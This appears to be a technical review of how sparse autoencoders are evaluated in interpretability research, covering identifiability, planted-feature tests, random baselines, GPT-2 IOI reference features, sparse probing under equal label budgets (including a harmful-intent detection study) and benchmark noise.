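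The proof builds f in steps. Pass each factor through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1 (call this step F). Apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, so that each entry becomes a standard normal variable. Then rotate the whole vector with a matrix R that has no zero entries. The density of independent standard normal variables depends only on the length of the vector, and a rotation preserves length, so the rotated vector has the same distribution as before. Finally, undo the first two steps:

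f = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F

For any process that generates images from z, a second process could start from f(z), apply f⁻¹, and continue exactly like the first. Both produce the same images with the same probabilities, so collecting more images can't show which process produced them. For example, if size s and brightness b are independent standard normal variables, then so are (s + b)/√2 and (s − b)/√2. If a method finds s and b rather than the two mixtures, it does so because of its built-in assumptions or by luck.

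Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images with known factors. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but no score computed without labels reliably identified those models.

A follow-up by Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2020), *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, covered over 52,000 models. Among models trained without labels, labels for between 0.01% and 0.5% of the images were enough to pick out good ones, even when those labels were imprecise or incomplete. A method can therefore learn the right factors without labels, but researchers may still need a few labels to tell that it has.

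Unlike the theorem, SAEs assume that each feature contributes along a fixed direction and that only a few features are active at once. Suppose that s and b are usually zero and rarely active together. A vector with s = 1 and b = 0 then has one active feature in the original description but two in the mixed one, and the penalty on active features rises from 1 to √2. Sparsity can therefore favor the original description over the mixed one. The theorem also does not formally apply to such variables, because a quantity that is exactly zero most of the time has no density.

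This doesn't guarantee that an SAE will find the right features. The assumption may be false of the model, as in the earlier example with the cities, where every vector carried two attributes and the sparser description was wrong. Even if the assumption is true, the best sparse dictionary can be infeasible to compute, and the data may not determine it without fairly strong conditions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites older results showing both problems.

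### An SAE trained on the true values

A direct way to measure what missing labels cost is to train one network on the true feature values and another without them. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, where they ask why two networks that store the same features can look dissimilar. Their artificial networks store n = 1,024 features in a vector of only m numbers:

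y = Az

Here z lists the feature values, of which only k (32 or 64) are non-zero, and the columns of A are the features' directions. These directions overlap because y has fewer dimensions than there are features. Researchers call this superposition. Compressed sensing theory guarantees that z can be recovered exactly from y if A is suitable and m is at least on the order of k ln(n/k). That expression is about 111 for k = 32 and 177 for k = 64, although the true threshold may differ by a constant factor.

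The guarantee helps someone who already knows A. An SAE has to learn the directions from examples of y, which is harder.

The supervised network learns a compression D and a decoder E together, so as to return the true values:

ẑ = TopK(E D z), with loss ‖z − ẑ‖²

The unsupervised SAE receives only y and learns to copy it:

ŷ = D_u TopK(E_u y), with loss ‖y − ŷ‖²

TopK keeps only the k largest entries, as in a top-k SAE. Liu and colleagues gave the unsupervised SAE the true values of n and k, which nobody knows for a language model. They trained each version on pairs of systems and used linear regression to test how well the features recovered from one system predict the other.

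When the true values are used in training, the regression explains nearly all the variance as long as m stays above the threshold. In this range, the SAE trained without them scores much higher than the raw vectors and close to the supervised network. Liu and colleagues call the gap to the supervised network small, but they plot it without giving a number. Below the threshold, every version gets worse.

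This result seems too favourable to SAEs, because linear regression doesn't test individual features. If an SAE recovered s + b and s − b instead of s and b, a regression on its features would fit exactly as well. The small distance shows that the SAE kept nearly all the information, but this score can't distinguish the factors from their mixtures, which is what the theorem was about.

The supervised network also had an advantage beyond labels. It learned D as well as E, so it could pack the features in a way that made them easy for its own decoder to unpack. Language models are not trained to make their features easy to decode, so the supervised curve may be higher than any decoder could reach on a real model.

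### Planted features, one at a time

Korznikov and colleagues scored individual features. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features with random directions, with about 20 active in each vector. For each true feature, they found the SAE direction with the highest cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, around 0 for unrelated ones). They set all four types of SAE to use the correct number of features and average number of active ones.

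All features are equally common in one version, but their frequencies vary widely in the other, as they seem to in real models. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four types on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features.

| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies | Average best similarity on SynthSAEBench (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 |
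| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 features | 7–9% | 0.32 |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.31 |

The SAE types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. TopK allows a fixed number for every vector, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some vectors can use more. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs arrange their features in nested groups.

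With equal frequencies, missing labels can't explain the three failures, because TopK had no labels either and found nearly everything. Its success is quite surprising, since the rule of thumb from compressed sensing gives 20 × ln(160), or about 102 numbers, and the vectors have 100. TopK's result is a better ceiling here than a supervised result would be, because it shows that these data were enough without labels.

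With unequal frequencies there is no such ceiling. Half the features are active in fewer than about one vector in 2,200, and the rarest are active in roughly three in a million. All four types found mostly the common features. Korznikov and colleagues didn't train a network on the true values for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 57% that TopK missed could be found at all.

The three failing types still explained about 67% of the variance with equal frequencies, and all four explained about 71% with unequal ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction doesn't imply the right features. That is true, although 67% isn't very good here, because the artificial data contain no noise and the true features with their true values would explain all the variance.

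### Random directions as a baseline

Real models don't come with a list of true features, but a researcher can still ask how well an SAE would score if it had learned much less. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, with 73,728 features each, alongside three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions. Only the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, learns.
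- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder directions and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They compared all of them on reconstruction, on probing with the single most informative feature, and on editing facts about cities with RAVEL. These are the results for BatchTopK, averaged over three seeds:

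| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Both probing and editing use labels to select features. For probing, the researchers pick the feature whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples. For editing, they train a mask, much as in DBM. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, selecting with labels will find some that happen to correlate with the concept. Random baselines are therefore a good measure of how much of an "unsupervised" score comes from the selection.

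Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against the SAEs' 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and neither baseline is random in the part that matters most for its test.

The frozen encoder is a more relevant baseline for probing than the frozen decoder, because probes use the values that the encoder computes, and the version with the frozen decoder has a fully trained encoder. The frozen encoder scores 0.64 and guessing would give 0.50, so random encoder directions still account for about 14 of the trained SAE's 22 points above chance.

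Only the soft-frozen decoder keeps up on editing, and it has considerable freedom to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any target at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the soft-frozen directions have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given true feature, but 0.6 could be enough for editing. Raising the required similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and still allows a similarity of about 0.3 to a chosen target.

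With fully random decoder directions, the editing score falls to 0.55. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.50, as it does on MIB's version of RAVEL, so training the decoder raises the score's margin over that baseline from about 5 points to 22.

At layer 19 of Gemma-2, however, the trained SAE scores only 0.51 and the baselines score between 0.49 and 0.51. The versions are equal there only because none of them can edit anything.

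The significance tests also support a weaker claim than "match". Across two models, three layers and several baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even though each test had only three seeds per version.

The results for automatic descriptions are harder to explain away. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, wrote a description of each feature, and a second copy used it to predict which passages activate the feature. These predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. A high score is therefore weak evidence that training moved the directions to the model's own features.

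### Different seeds, different features

Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that SAE directions move little early in training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. If starting points matter this much, SAEs that start from different directions should learn different features.

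In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that they shared just 30% of their features.

A test that requires particular features could therefore give two such SAEs quite different scores, even though they had the same method, text and access to labels. Reporting only the better score would mean using the test's labels for tuning, as in the work on images. But the low overlap doesn't show that either SAE is wrong. Two different sets of features might be equally useful for changing what the model does, so a fair test has to allow for this.

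### Reference features for GPT-2 small

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) designed such a test for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Their test includes SAEs, which MIB's IOI test omitted.

In an IOI prompt, one name (say, Mary) occurs once and is the right answer, while another (John) occurs twice. Earlier research found that some attention heads detect the repeated name and pass on its identity and position. Other heads then avoid that name and copy the other one. This suggests three causal variables: the name that occurs once (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of them comes first (Pos).

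Makelov and colleagues compute a supervised dictionary as follows:

1. Generate 20,000 prompts from templates. The values of IO, S and Pos are known for each prompt because the template was filled in with them.
2. Run GPT-2 small on every prompt p and record the vector a(p) at one place in the network, such as the output of one attention head.
3. For each value of each variable, average the vectors of all prompts with that value and subtract the overall average. For Mary as the name that occurs once, this gives u_IO=Mary = E[a(p) | IO = Mary] − E[a(p)].
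4. Approximate each vector by the overall average plus three features: â(p) = E[a(p)] + u_IO + u_S + u_Pos.

To change Mary to Alex, they add one feature and remove another:

a* = a(p) + u_IO=Alex − u_IO=Mary

The cities from the earlier worked example show why averaging can be enough. Tokyo's vector is (2, 0) and Delhi's is (0, 2), so their average, the feature for Asia, is (1, 1). The feature for Europe is (−1, −1), and the overall average is zero. Moving Paris to Asia gives (−2, 0) + (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (0, 2), which is correct.

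If the sample had contained only Tokyo and Paris, the feature for Asia would have been (2, 0), and the same edit would have turned Paris into Tokyo, changing its coast attribute as well as its continent. Averages work for IOI because the prompts vary the three variables independently. For variables that occur together, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all features at once by least squares.

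These dictionaries need only the values of the variables in each prompt, as a probe does, whereas DAS needs counterfactual labels. They are not optimized for successful edits, so the editing test is a real test of the reference dictionaries as well as of the SAE.

The reference could still have failed, because the reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour poorly when the researchers described the prompts by their first, second and third names instead. A more flexible description, with separate features for each combination of name and order, produced almost the same reconstructions as the original three variables.

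### Tests that accept other features

An SAE might have no feature for "John" and still represent the name well. Suppose each feature covers two names, and each name has two features, each shared with a different name. Then no feature closely matches the reference, but replacing two features would change the name. Makelov and colleagues describe this possibility and say that their SAEs resemble it more than the other arrangements they considered. They therefore test what a dictionary can be used to do.

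The simplest tests use only the reconstructions, so they don't depend on what any feature means. One replaces the model's vectors with their reconstructions and measures how much of the model's preference for the right name remains. Without any intervention, the right name's log-probability is about 3.3 higher than the repeated name's. The opposite test removes the reconstruction, keeping only the average and the reconstruction error, and checks whether the preference disappears.

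For the editing test, take a source prompt and a target prompt that differ in one variable. The researchers search for at most k features to remove from the source vector or add from the target's, so as to minimise

‖ a(source) − Σ removed features + Σ added features − a(target) ‖²

With k = 2, an SAE can swap one feature for another, as the reference does. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next token as it would with the target's actual vector in place. An SAE with one feature for each full combination of names and order could succeed trivially by replacing everything at once. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes.

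The original type of SAE did markedly worse than the reference. Gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly, were competitive with it, and TopK SAEs especially so. Editing got much worse in a control with random decoder directions, which agrees with the drop in RAVEL scores when Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder.

The SAEs that performed about as well as the reference had a good deal of help. The search chooses features separately for each edit, with access to the target vector, while the reference always applies the same two averages. The SAEs were somewhat less competitive under a stricter version of the search, which chooses features by how well their activity matches the relevant name and so also requires labels. The researchers also set the TopK SAEs to three active features because the reference has three. The result shows that an SAE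 can learn a useful dictionary without labels, provided that labels are available for every later step.

In a second task, GPT-2 small must continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. Changing only two SAE features gave the same prediction as the target's vector in 90% of cases, compared with 38% when nothing was changed.

### Task text and general text

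All the successful SAEs above were trained on prompts for the task itself. Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs of the original type on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and these did worse on both reconstruction and editing. Edits with the task-trained SAEs changed two to six features, while edits with the web-trained ones had to change many more to have a noticeable effect, and sometimes even 32 weren't enough.

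Task prompts carry information about the variables, even though they aren't labels. When templates vary in little besides the names, their order, an object and a place, an SAE trained on them has few other things to represent. Whoever wrote the templates chose the variables. This supports the suspicion that the mixture model gained from training on MIB's own prompts.

The SAEs also differed in size and tuning. The task SAEs had 1,024 features and a wide search over settings. The others had 8,192 features, of which between 20% and 90% were never or almost never active, and training them took too much compute for a similar search.

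Another experiment used a small model trained on children's stories, with prompts such as "Tom really loved cats. Tom also really loved football. So Tom really loved both". When the researchers inserted a vector from a prompt with another animal, the model ranked the new animal above the five others in 77% of cases. Using the supervised features achieved this in 73% of cases, and the sport stayed correct in 83%. Changing up to eight features in TopK SAEs trained on the model's general training text didn't reproduce the full effect. The supervised result shows that the animal is stored as a simple direction, so the shortfall must come from the SAEs, their training text or the small number of changes.

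### What a shortfall can mean

A ceiling is the best result that someone has obtained with labels, using features of a particular form. Makelov and colleagues' reference represents each value of a variable with one fixed vector, always at the same strength. A more flexible reference might do better, so their result is a lower limit on the best possible result.

The four comparisons gave the SAEs quite different kinds of help:

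| Comparison | Labels or known values behind the reference | Help given to the SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | true feature values, for fitting | true number of features, true k |
| Korznikov and colleagues, artificial data | true directions, for scoring only | true number of features, true average number active |
| Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma-2 | none for fitting; the same labelled selection as for the SAEs | labels to select features |
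| Makelov and colleagues | values of IO, S and Pos, for fitting | target vectors or labels to select features; three active features for TopK |

Missing labels explain a shortfall when several solutions fit the unlabelled data about equally well and only some of them are right. Researchers can test for this by training SAEs with many seeds and settings, choosing among them with a small labelled set, and checking whether this closes the gap to the reference. If it does, the method could find the right features, but researchers needed labels to tell which runs had found them, as with the models trained on images.

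When a method trained without labels does poorly, the method is at fault if another does well on the same data, also without labels. TopK's results showed this for the three methods compared with it on the artificial features and, to a lesser extent, for the original type of SAE on IOI.

An SAE can also reach a lower training loss by leaving out features that matter to the model. In one attention head of GPT-2 small, the names in the IO and S roles affect the output by about the same amount. Under the best settings, Makelov and colleagues found a reasonably matching SAE feature for 85% of the names in the IO role but only 10% in the S role. They had trained on 100,000 prompts, more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of names and order, so a lack of data is an unlikely cause. The reference features for S were slightly smaller in magnitude than those for IO, and when the researchers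 shrank the IO features, the SAEs found more of the S features. Omitting a small feature raises the training loss less than omitting a large one, regardless of how important each is to the model.

In a toy example with two clusters of points, they also found that an SAE with 1,000 features could reach a lower loss than the intended solution with one feature per cluster. This held for every penalty they tried, with losses estimated for unlimited data. Choosing the SAE with the lowest loss would therefore favor the wrong solution. A few labels might help to choose a better one, but only if training produces it.

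A badly chosen reference is the likely cause of a poor result when the reference itself fails to preserve or change the model's behaviour, as the version with first, second and third names did. It is also the likely cause when an SAE edits the model as well as the reference does but scores poorly on similarity to it. In that case the SAE has only divided the vector differently, and the similarity score penalises it for differing from a person's choice of variables.

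## Sparse probing with equal labels

Probing makes it easy to give a supervised method and an SAE the same labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, comparing probes on SAE features with probes on raw internal vectors. They expected SAE features to help when labels were scarce or unreliable, because the probe would only need to pick out a few meaningful features. On average, the features didn't help under any of the conditions they tried.

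### The same examples for both probes

The tasks range from spotting the phrase "living room" to judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. For each prompt, Kantamneni and colleagues took the layer 20 internal vector of Gemma-2 9B at the last token. Their baselines are five kinds of classifier trained on these vectors: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

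The SAE probes use the public Gemma Scope SAEs. Each probe keeps the k features whose average activity differs most between the two classes, the rule Korznikov and colleagues later used to pick a single feature. It then fits a logistic regression to those k features. The researchers used k = 16 and k = 128, with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features. Labels therefore select the features and set the probe's weights, but they don't change the SAE.

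The score for every probe is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Taking the best test result from each side would favour the side with more attempts. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imitate someone who has several methods to hand and must choose one without seeing the test set. In what they call the "quiver of arrows", they pick the method with the highest AUC on validation data, first from the baselines B alone and then from the baselines and the SAE probes S together:

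gain = AUC_test(best of B ∪ S on validation) − AUC_test(best of B on validation)

The validation data come from the same n labelled examples. With more than 128 examples, the researchers set aside a fifth. With 13 to 128, they split the examples into six parts and hold out each part in turn, and with 4 to 12, they hold out two examples at a time. With 2 or 3, they score each method on its training data.

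The gain measures how much SAE probes add to the baselines, not how good they are on their own. An SAE probe that matched the best baseline on every task would have a gain of zero. The gain can also be negative, because a probe that does well on the validation data by luck may replace a better one. The researchers acknowledge that adding several SAE probes makes this more likely. But the best SAE probe still did worse than the baseline when they compared the two directly.

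### Results from 2 to 1,024 examples

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing; up to 1,024 balanced examples | slightly lower average test AUC |
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 | no meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | share of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | no meaningful average gain at any ratio |
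| Label noise | share of flipped labels, from 0% to 50% | no meaningful average gain at any level |
| Covariate shift | altered test prompts on 8 tasks | often worse than logistic regression |

The validation data don't resemble the test data under label noise and covariate shift, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression instead. They also tested Llama-3.1 8B under every condition except covariate shift, and again found no advantage.

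With very few examples, validation scores hardly distinguish the methods. If there is one example of each class, nearly any probe ranks the two correctly, and all methods tie with a score of 1. Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes, which is why they picked SAE probes mostly at small training sizes. If SAE probes were better on average with a handful of labels, that advantage should therefore have appeared in the gain, but it didn't.

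An earlier post by Kantamneni and Engels was more optimistic. On over 60 tasks, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of all combinations of task and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. The baseline in each case was whichever of five did best on the test set, which made it harder to beat. But the researchers had also chosen their SAE because it won most often on the test set. The average margins of victory and defeat were both largest at small training sizes, so SAE probes could still have been worse on average there despite winning 35% of the time. The researchers have since added a notice to the post saying that their results are now "substantially more negative".

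The same post reported that SAE probes won on more than 60% of tasks when many labels were wrong. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh report that when they chose between the methods on validation data instead of test data, they couldn't reliably tell which would do better. They concluded that their earlier wins of this kind were probably due to chance.

One SAE feature in the covariate-shift tests was clearly too narrow. It detected "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. It wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Subhash and Josh attribute this to the SAEs' training text, which was mostly English. Logistic regression trained on the same English labels did better in French, so the model's internal vector evidently contained information common to both languages that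 this feature missed.

Equal labels aren't enough if one side sees more of the prompt. On a random selection of 60 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use each feature's highest activity over all tokens, while the baselines still saw only the last token. The SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then added a baseline that also reads every token, with two learned vectors q and v:

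score = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t), where the weights a_t are the softmax of q · x_t

Softmax turns the values q · x_t into positive weights that add up to 1, so q determines which tokens count and v determines what the probe detects in them. With this baseline included, and validation data used to choose between last-token and all-token versions of both the SAE and baseline probes, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The drop was only six or seven tasks, but it removed most of the apparent advantage.

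### Less information, fewer labels

There is a simple argument that a probe on SAE features starts behind. The features are a function of the vector, f = E(x), so any classifier g on the features is also a classifier on the vector: first compute E(x), then apply g. With unlimited labels and no limit on the type of classifier, the vector can't do worse:

max_h AUC(h(x)) ≥ max_g AUC(g(E(x)))

Keeping only k features loses more. As Subhash and Josh put it, SAE probing represents a space of about 3,500 dimensions with about 100.

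The inequality doesn't strictly apply to linear probes, because the encoder isn't linear. Take a vector with a single entry x and two features, f₁ = ReLU(x − 1) and f₂ = ReLU(−x − 1). Their sum is positive exactly when x is above 1 or below −1. A linear probe on the two features can therefore detect extreme values of x, which no linear probe on x itself can do, however many labels it is trained on. SAE probes could in principle beat logistic regression this way. But the baselines include classifiers that can learn such rules from the raw vector, and logistic regression still came first most often, so the 113 tasks seem to depend little on such rules.

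The argument for SAE features is that a sparse basis could make a good probe easier to find. One of the SAEs for Gemma-2 9B has about 131,000 features, of which about 193 are active at a time. Suppose that exactly one of them detects the concept, and that all the others are equally common and independent of it and of each other. With one positive and one negative example, about 193 features are active on the positive and inactive on the negative. With two of each, the number of wrong features that fit by chance is about

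131,000 × (193 / 131,000)² ≈ 0.28

Four labelled examples could then be enough for an SAE probe. Logistic regression on the raw vector has to fit about 3,500 weights, and many different directions separate four examples perfectly. In practice, prompts from one task share a topic and a format, so many features are active together and an SAE probe would need more than four examples.

Both arguments can be right, and the better method then depends on the number of labelled examples. As an invented example, suppose that accuracy after n labelled examples is 0.96 − 3.2/n for the raw vector and 0.92 − 0.8/n for the SAE features. The SAE probe's accuracy has a lower limit but approaches it faster.

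| Labelled examples | Raw vector | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The curves cross at 60 examples, so a study that tested only at 1,000 examples would find the raw vector clearly better, while one that tested only at 20 would find it clearly worse.

Kantamneni and colleagues' results don't show such a crossing on average, since SAE probes brought no gain at any size, but individual tasks may still have one. In the earlier post, SAE probes were significantly better with few examples at telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. The probe relied on a feature for a full stop at the end, which was more common in ChatGPT's texts. The sparse basis did make a predictive feature quick to find, as the argument implies it should, but that feature detected final punctuation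 rather than authorship.

### Detecting harmful intent

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested another possible advantage of SAE probes, that they generalize better to prompts unlike those they were trained on. They expected this because a probe limited to a few features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wording meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and used 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, which the probes had not seen in training.

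A linear probe on the raw vector had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. Single SAE features did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. Probes on five or more features closed most of the gap, and about 20 features were enough to fit the training data. But these probes did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of prompt, the opposite of what the team had expected.

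The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the vector, which uses all active features. Their AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of probes on the raw vector for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower for new ones. The AUC on new kinds was about 0.95, so the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 5% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the probe on the raw vector. This difference would matter a good deal in a filter for harmful requests.

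The SAEs' original training text could have been the problem, since it included no replies from the chat model. Further training on chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe and reduced the loss from reconstruction to 0.039. Adding the probes' training prompts to the chats made no significant difference. Makelov and colleagues had found that SAEs trained on task prompts did better than SAEs trained on web pages, but their prompts followed a few templates, while the probes' prompts were far more varied.

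The linear probe also benefited from the SAEs. One of the best SAE features for separating the original training classes was a question mark detector, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other accidental differences before training either kind of probe. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found the full-stop problem with logistic regression as well, by checking which tokens in general text it scored highest.

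After this work and other negative results on unlearning and steering, the team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority. Their experiment used 4,046 labelled examples, so it can't show how well SAE probes perform with few labels.

### Would a perfect SAE win?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the conclusion that the results count against SAEs in particular. He argued that even if an SAE split the model's vectors perfectly into meaningful features, sparse probes on those features might still not generalise much better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is a question about classification rather than SAEs.

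A member of the DeepMind team replied that the results on harmful intent were only one reason for the change of priorities. He said he would have been content with SAE probes that nearly matched the linear probe, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAE was poor. Whatever the cause, if linear probes can do an important job that SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs as a tool.

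Marks is right about the sparse probes. If the model represents harmful intent through fifty concepts, a probe limited to five features will miss most of them even with a perfect SAE. The gap's size doesn't settle the matter either, since it was large with one feature but mostly closed with five. But his argument doesn't explain the result for reconstructions. A perfect SAE would reproduce the vector exactly, so a linear probe would perform the same on both. The loss of 0.048 on new prompts must therefore come from the SAE's reconstruction error, and it is the best evidence in the post against these SAEs specifically.

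Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage over ordinary probes. They suggest testing this on small models whose true features researchers already know, such as those trained on board games.

Commenters on the post by Subhash and Josh discussed another handicap for sparse probes. All 113 tasks used layer 20, which the researchers chose because the baselines performed best there. The model might represent a concept with a single feature at layer 12 but have only many loosely related features by layer 20. A probe on the whole vector can combine hundreds of weak clues, whereas a sparse probe can use only 16 or 128. Another commenter agreed that this somewhat favours ordinary probes but doubted that it made a big difference.

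The proposed remedy was to add every method at a range of layers to the quiver. This would work with 1,000 labelled examples, but with ten, most of the added candidates would tie, so the choice of layer would be close to random. The layer would have to be chosen using other tasks, and the labels from those tasks would then have to be counted too.

Marks would rather test SAEs by letting people read the feature descriptions and decide which features a classifier may use. This could help when nobody can collect labels that separate the intended concept from an accidental cue, for example when a classifier of professions relies on gender. The DeepMind side doubted such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

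### What counts as an equal budget

The quiver of arrows is a published procedure for keeping selection honest, and it makes fitting, feature selection and validation share the same n examples. It leaves out several other things that a full account would include:

| Resource | Probes on raw vectors | Probes on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for fitting | n examples | the same n, for the probe only |
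| Labels for selecting features | not needed | the same n |
| Labels for tuning within a task | part of n | part of n |
| Labels for settings shared by all tasks | layer | layer, choice of SAE, k |
| Judgements by language models | none | none in the main tests |
| Unlabelled text | none | the SAE's training text |

The most obvious omission is the labels used to choose the shared settings. Kantamneni and colleagues used test AUC to choose k and the SAEs, which they call a slight leak. With 113 tasks and an average of 1,945 test examples each, those choices drew on about 220,000 labels, even for the experiments that trained a probe on two examples. The leak probably did little harm, because the researchers chose only a few settings for all the tasks. It also favoured the SAE probes, so it can't explain why they did worse. But showing that SAE probes work with ten labels would require choosing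 the settings on tasks outside the test.

In the invented example, suppose someone uses 30 of the task's labels to choose the SAE and k before training the probe. At a total budget of 40 labels, the SAE probe has only ten training examples and scores 0.84, while the probe on the raw vector scores 0.88. When those 30 labels are counted, the SAE probe is no longer ahead at any budget.

The label budget should also include labels from a language model, even if they are feature descriptions. In one experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the top eight features for a task and OpenAI's o1 rank them by relevance. Dropping the least relevant features improved AUC on altered prompts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but failed on a third. o1 needed information about the task to judge that "mentions of living rooms" was relevant. With the same information, it could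 have labeled more training sentences for logistic regression, including some in French. An even comparison could give both methods the same number of language model calls, with no restriction on how they are used.

Such labels also need checking. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a collection labelled for grammaticality, their votes differed from 25% of the original labels. A panel of native speakers had disagreed with 13%. Subhash and Josh found that the models' answers depended on the wording of the prompt. If a test treats such votes as correct, an SAE feature may score well because it matches the language models' judgments of grammaticality, even where those are wrong.

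Unlabelled training data is harder to express as a number of labels. Training an SAE can take more than a billion tokens, but researchers only have to do it once and can then use the SAE on any number of tasks. That much training isn't justified for a single probe, but it might be for a thousand. It therefore makes more sense to report the amount and type of unlabelled text separately than to convert it into a number of labelled examples. The baselines should also make use of unlabelled text, for instance through principal components computed on the same general text.

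### How reliable the metrics are

Even with a fair budget, a benchmark may be too noisy to distinguish one SAE from another. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the metrics in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. These include an older sparse-probing test with 5 datasets and a newer one, sae-probes, based on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues.

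Two other metrics measure the effect of removing features that researchers selected with labels. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing the features for one class, such as one profession, damages the probe for that class but not the probes for the others. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe deliberately trained on biased data, in which, for example, all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the gender features are removed.

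Chanin first ran every metric five times on one unchanged SAE for Gemma-2 2B, varying only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs must differ by about 3.93 × s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level.

| Metric | Labelled datasets | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 113 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
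| sae-probes, k = 5 | 113 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Older sparse probing, k = 1 | 5 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Older sparse probing, k = 5 | 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 2 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 2 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

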